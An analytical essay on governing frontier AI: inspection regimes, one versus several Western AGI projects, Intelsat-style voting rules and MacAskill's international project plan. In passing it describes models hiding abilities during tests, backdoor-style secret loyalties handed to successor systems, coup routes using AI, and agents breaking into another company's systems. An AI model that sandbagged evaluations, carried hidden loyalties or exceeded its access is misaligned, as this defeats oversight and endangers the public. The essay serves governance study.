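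This objection is strong against a catch-up laboratory founded mainly for safety, but weaker against one that governments want for economic or strategic reasons, since they might not spend the same money on a treaty. It also doesn't explain how inspectors would know whether a developer had crossed a limit. They could count chips and check electricity use, but they would have to test a model to find out what it can do. The International Center for Future Generations notes that no set of tests can cover every situation, and that an advanced model might recognise a test and hide its abilities.

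Inspectors therefore need skilled staff, computing power and research of their own. In 2024 a group of leading AI scientists called for expert oversight bodies with far more money, according to the University of Oxford (2024). They noted that the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. The FDA has a much wider job, so this 670-fold gap exaggerates the problem. But $10 million would pay for only three people at the $3.3 million a year that Leicht allows for each technical employee of a frontier project. An inspectorate could probably hire for less, as Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted people from industry.

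A safety laboratory could supply some of this expertise by training inspectors, designing tests and developing ways to check that countries are keeping to a treaty. Both Hastings-Woodhouse and the Centre for Future Generations propose research on chips that would help reveal how their owners use them. Such tools would help most with undeclared sites. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed its secret weapons programme.

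None of this requires the inspectors to build a frontier model. The IAEA has laboratories near Vienna that analyse samples from nuclear sites, but it does not make weapons. Having one organisation both develop and inspect frontier AI would also be risky. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics complained for years that the two jobs conflicted. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency. A joint laboratory that trained frontier models would need outside inspectors for the same reason.

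## Who would control the most capable systems?

Inspectors can report that a laboratory has broken its rules, but someone else needs the power to stop the laboratory. Supporters and opponents of a joint laboratory both worry about concentrated control, but they don't always mean the same thing by it.

### Four kinds of control

There are at least four ways to control an AI system. An owner can sell it and keep the profits. Someone decides who may use it. Whoever sets its goals decides what it refuses to do and whose orders it follows when two people disagree. Someone may also have the right to shut it down.

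Different people can hold these powers. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but its founders can outvote them on most matters. The US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without owning them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain their own copy to follow different goals, and nobody can shut down every copy.

The members of a joint laboratory might likewise own equal shares but let one government decide when to stop a training run. Public ownership therefore doesn't determine who controls a laboratory.

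### The case against a few companies

Frontier AI's high fixed costs give it many features of a natural monopoly, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge.

High costs reduce the number of companies, but not necessarily to one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a second company has a reason to enter if revenue is more than double the cost of training. If customers pay developers $40 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and each developer needs the $6.6 billion training run projected for 2028, the market can support six developers. If training costs then multiply by 2.4 each year while that revenue grows by 50%, the market can support three developers a year later and two the year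 after that.

Even with six companies, most people would have no say. A French voter cannot remove an American company's board, or the American government that regulates it. Belfield objects that most people would have little guarantee of sharing the benefits. Companies may also hide how far ahead they are. Forethought notes that in April 2025 they had no duty to tell the public what the models they used internally could do.

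Defenders of the market reply that rivals keep an eye on each other. Hugging Face's disclosure of the July 2026 break-in, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, is some evidence for this, but Hugging Face knew about the break-in because it was the victim. The leading companies evidently see little of each other's work, since Altman has admitted that he doesn't know whether Anthropic's methods are safe.

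Having several companies also makes it easier for one of them to refuse a government, but the refusal matters less. In 2026, Anthropic was able to keep its limits on military use and take the Pentagon to court, which a government laboratory could hardly have done. But the Pentagon had alternatives, because it also had contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals.

### One Western project or several

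Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, has carefully compared a single Western AGI project with several competing ones, considering racing, theft and concentration of power.

A merger would end most racing between Western developers, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could achieve some of the same effect. The merger's influence on China is harder to predict. Combining the West's chips could give the project a longer lead and more time to pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, and bureaucracy might slow the Western project. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to defend a pause.

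The effect on theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but thieves would have more to gain. If each of three projects had an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%. One project with equally good defences would have a 10% risk, but this advantage would disappear if extra attacks raised the risk to 27%.

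Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the competitors best able to expose abuse. The merged project would also have less reason to sell its best models soon and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would be closer to the American government, which has "only one President" however many projects there are.

The founders could limit a single project's power by letting several companies adapt and sell its models, or by banning it from political lobbying and from buying media companies. But a later leader could drop these policies, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its models to stay in business, whatever its leader wants. This is the most persuasive part of the argument for competition, though a government can also end competition by letting companies merge or by taking them over.

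Forethought concludes that a merger is "probably net bad", but is very unsure. Its answer depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of AI, a risk it puts below 10%. Suppose a merger would halve that risk but raise the risk of dictatorship from 2% to 8%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, the merger lowers it by 5 percentage points, which is less than the 6-point rise in the risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 40%, the merger lowers it by 20 points, which far outweighs the same 6-point rise. This helps explain why people who expect a catastrophe, such as Hausenloy and colleagues, will accept a monopoly. Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce the risk of losing control by much, so halving it is a generous assumption.

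Belfield's partnership is the kind of merger that worries Forethought. He would allow private developers, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, which could later pass them on to licensed companies. Belfield concedes that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but replies that rising costs are already concentrating the industry. That is true, but a customer turned away by one of four developers can still try the other three, an option that a monopoly would remove.

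The objection does not apply to a middle-power laboratory that competes with American companies. It would add an independent developer and give some countries a supplier outside the United States and China. It could concentrate power within its member states if it absorbed their private developers, but it would make power less concentrated worldwide.

### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's report on coups considers AI that outperforms leading human experts at tasks such as hacking, planning and designing weapons. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI could remove this dependence in three ways. Armies and governments could replace people with systems that openly obey one leader. A developer could build systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly work for one person. Or a few people could keep for themselves AI far better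 than anyone else's.

If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a chief executive could order a secretly loyal system to hide the same loyalty in the next generation, and an army could eventually buy a system that had it. Researchers have already trained simple models whose hidden purpose shows only when a signal appears. But Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a well-known system without colleagues noticing.

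The report describes four ways to seize power with military AI and considers how AI could help with more traditional methods. Some of these methods depend on a single project more than others.

| Route | How it works | Does it need a single project? |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Military robots obey a leader even when the order is illegal | No. Several suppliers could all follow the same bad rule |
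| Secret loyalty | A developer hides its own control in military systems | No, but it is easier if the army has one supplier and nobody else can check its work |
| Hacking | A group with much better AI takes over military machines | It needs a large lead, which a single project is more likely to have |
| Secret build-up | AI designs a private force and robots build it | It needs a large lead, but a company far ahead of its rivals could also do it |
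| Traditional coup or gradual takeover | A leader uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and attacks on opponents | No, but keeping the best AI from opponents helps |

Forethought thinks the danger of a coup is much greater with one project but still serious with several. Competition between developers would not protect a country whose army trained its robots to obey the president over the law. That country would need rules that prevent any one person from commanding enough robots to stage a coup.

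A merger would also make some of the recommended safeguards impossible. The report calls for armies to buy AI from several independent developers, which they can't do if only one exists. Auditors would have trouble finding a hidden loyalty if the project they were checking had much better AI than they did. For these reasons, the report advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other dangers.

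The report gives no probability for any of these scenarios, and most of the military ones require armies to use fully autonomous weapons widely. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but mature democracies have seldom had one. The report argues that these democracies have been safe largely because soldiers would refuse to take part, and that AI could remove this protection. The second claim seems right for an army of robots, but much less certain for an army that uses AI mainly for advice.

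### A paying share is not a share of control

Governments that own a laboratory together could stop one another from misusing it, if the voting rules let them. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, in proportion to what they pay, and a decision needs 51 votes to pass. The largest member cannot pass a decision alone, but it can with the support of either of the others. The two smaller members have only 50 votes together, so they cannot pass a decision without it.

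The member with 49 votes therefore has no more power than the member with one. Either can give the largest member a majority, but the two can't form a majority without it, so the largest member has a veto. A small change in the number of votes required would change how power is divided among the three.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | The largest with either of the others | The largest has a veto; the other two have equal power |
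| 52 | The two largest together | Each of the two has a veto; the smallest has no power |
| 100 | All three together | Each has a veto |

Members also need to decide what happens if a vote fails. If a training run continues until they vote to stop it, a member with a veto can keep it going even if everyone else wants to stop. If each stage needs new approval, the same member can stop the run but can't force it to continue. A government worried about safety should therefore care at least as much about this rule as about its share of the votes.

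### What Intelsat's members agreed

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, gave its largest member a veto but also required it to win support from other members. In the early 1960s the United States led in satellite communications, and the telephone company AT&T wanted to build a network. The government feared a private monopoly that would serve only rich countries. It also wanted to win influence in the developing world before the Soviet Union did. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states founded Intelsat.

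Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they used the system, initially estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%. Its share would fall as other countries joined, but never below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to persuade at least one European state.

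If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. European states could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever. Most decisions were unanimous.

Intelsat's founders had agreed to negotiate permanent terms later. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) came into force in February 1973. It capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the satellites, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. The United States had known it would probably lose influence, but had accepted this in return for a quick agreement and control over early choices, such as the type of satellite.

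Forethought thinks an AI project could work like Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. Intelsat shows that states can share a technology with both commercial and strategic value. It took only two years to set up, partly because the United States negotiated with a few allies and left the hardest questions for later. Its satellites reached every continent by 1969. The United States got the network it wanted, and its allies got access to the technology and some say in how Intelsat used it.

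Intelsat is weaker evidence that a powerful member would give up control of AI. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up votes that it would have struggled to keep. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the leader may expect its lead to grow, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up votes. Armed forces also built their own secret satellite systems, and no member could use a telephone network to overpower the others, so Intelsat's history doesn't show whether its largest member would have obeyed a vote that threatened its security.

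Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after it lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, but a treaty body, ITSO, still looks after some of their rights. In March 2007 more than two-thirds of the states at ITSO's assembly voted to protect the orbital positions and radio frequencies they consider their common heritage, according to its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026). An AI laboratory's founders could likewise keep a legal right of access if they sold it.

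### An Intelsat for AGI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a detailed plan. He tentatively prefers an international project to a purely American one or to regulated private companies, though concentration of power is one of his main worries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would found the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

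The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders a combined 15%. The plan would reserve 10% for countries that follow its rules, including those that don't join, and offer the other 23% to later investors. Companies could buy shares but not vote. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as limits on the model's goals or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

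A gap in these rules could give the United States just over two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought all of the 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American share of votes would rise to 67.5% (52 ÷ 77) unless the treaty fixed it at 52%. The rules would still require five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty at the end of the plan leaves out that condition. The plan warns that many of its details are probably wrong, and this gap would be easy to close.

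The plan argues that a group of democracies is less likely to abuse power than a single one. Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 5% chance of electing a leader who wants to misuse the project. The chance that at least six have such leaders at the same time is about one in a million. The real chance would be higher, because voters in different countries often move in the same direction. More importantly, this protection covers only major decisions. For ordinary decisions, a would-be dictator needs to win only the American election, so the chance is still 5%.

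### What would hold in a crisis

Safeguards are more likely to survive if they don't depend on anyone choosing to obey them. A leader who planned to seize power would not stop because they lost a vote. Crises also weaken scrutiny. Forethought expects governments at war or in a pandemic to use AI quickly and with less oversight.

| Safeguard | What would keep it working | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
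| Weighted votes and vetoes | Members accept the result | The country with the computers ignores it |
| Several sites | Each host controls the machines on its own territory | The largest host carries on with its own machines |
| Model split between members | Nobody can unlock it without enough of the others | Someone copies it while it is running |
| Guaranteed access | The supplier keeps its promise, or users already have a copy | The supplier's government orders it to stop |
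| Outside audit | Auditors have a legal right of entry and enough skill | Secrecy laws, or AI much better than the auditors' own |
| Threat to stop supplying chips | Members own the factories | The laboratory already has enough chips |
| Independent rivals | They have their own money, staff and models | A government merges them or takes them over |

MacAskill's plan would put half of the computers outside the United States and give every founder access to emergency shutdown switches. It would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI.

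Encryption and shutdown switches would help, but less than they first appear to. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so soldiers who seized a working data centre might get a usable copy. The plan proposes encryption only if it is technically feasible. A shutdown switch on American soil would work only as long as American guards left it connected. Other founders could turn off their own half of the computers, but the United States would still have the rest.

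Shutdown switches can also be too easy to use. If any of nine founders could stop the project alone, and each had an independent 5% chance a year of doing so by mistake or to win concessions, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be 37% a year. Requiring several founders to agree would reduce this risk but make it harder to stop the project in a real emergency.

Guaranteed access mostly depends on goodwill. A contract would not have kept Anthropic's two models available in June 2026, because the company had to obey its government. Countries would be safer with a copy of the model on their own computers, despite the greater risk of theft. As a compromise, Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute.

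A limit of this kind is better than a rule that the developer must share each model after six months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-month-old model has about a third of the newest model's effective compute. If AI took over AI research and effective compute grew 10,000-fold in a year, it would have only 1%. A delay that looks harmless today could therefore leave everyone else far behind when access mattered most.

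Audits are better at preventing a crisis than at ending one. To find a secret loyalty, auditors would need to examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Secrecy rules can hinder this. Staff who could go to prison for leaking, as at MAGIC, would need a protected way to report abuse. Belfield recommends whistleblower protections and oversight by Congress and the courts. He also notes that secrecy contributed to false alarms in the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers and missiles than the United States.

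Belfield's proposal would give allies little formal power. He expects the American government to make the decisions and to inform or consult its allies, because other voting systems could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. The allies' main protection would be their right to leave. Threatening to leave would be a serious threat while the project still needs their money and chips, but a much weaker one in an emergency, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years.

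The Manhattan Project shows how little an ally can rely on goodwill. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research. In 1944 President Roosevelt secretly promised Winston Churchill that full cooperation would continue after the war, but Roosevelt died the following April. In 1946 Congress, which knew nothing of the promise, passed a law that ended most of this cooperation. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it first tested in 1952.
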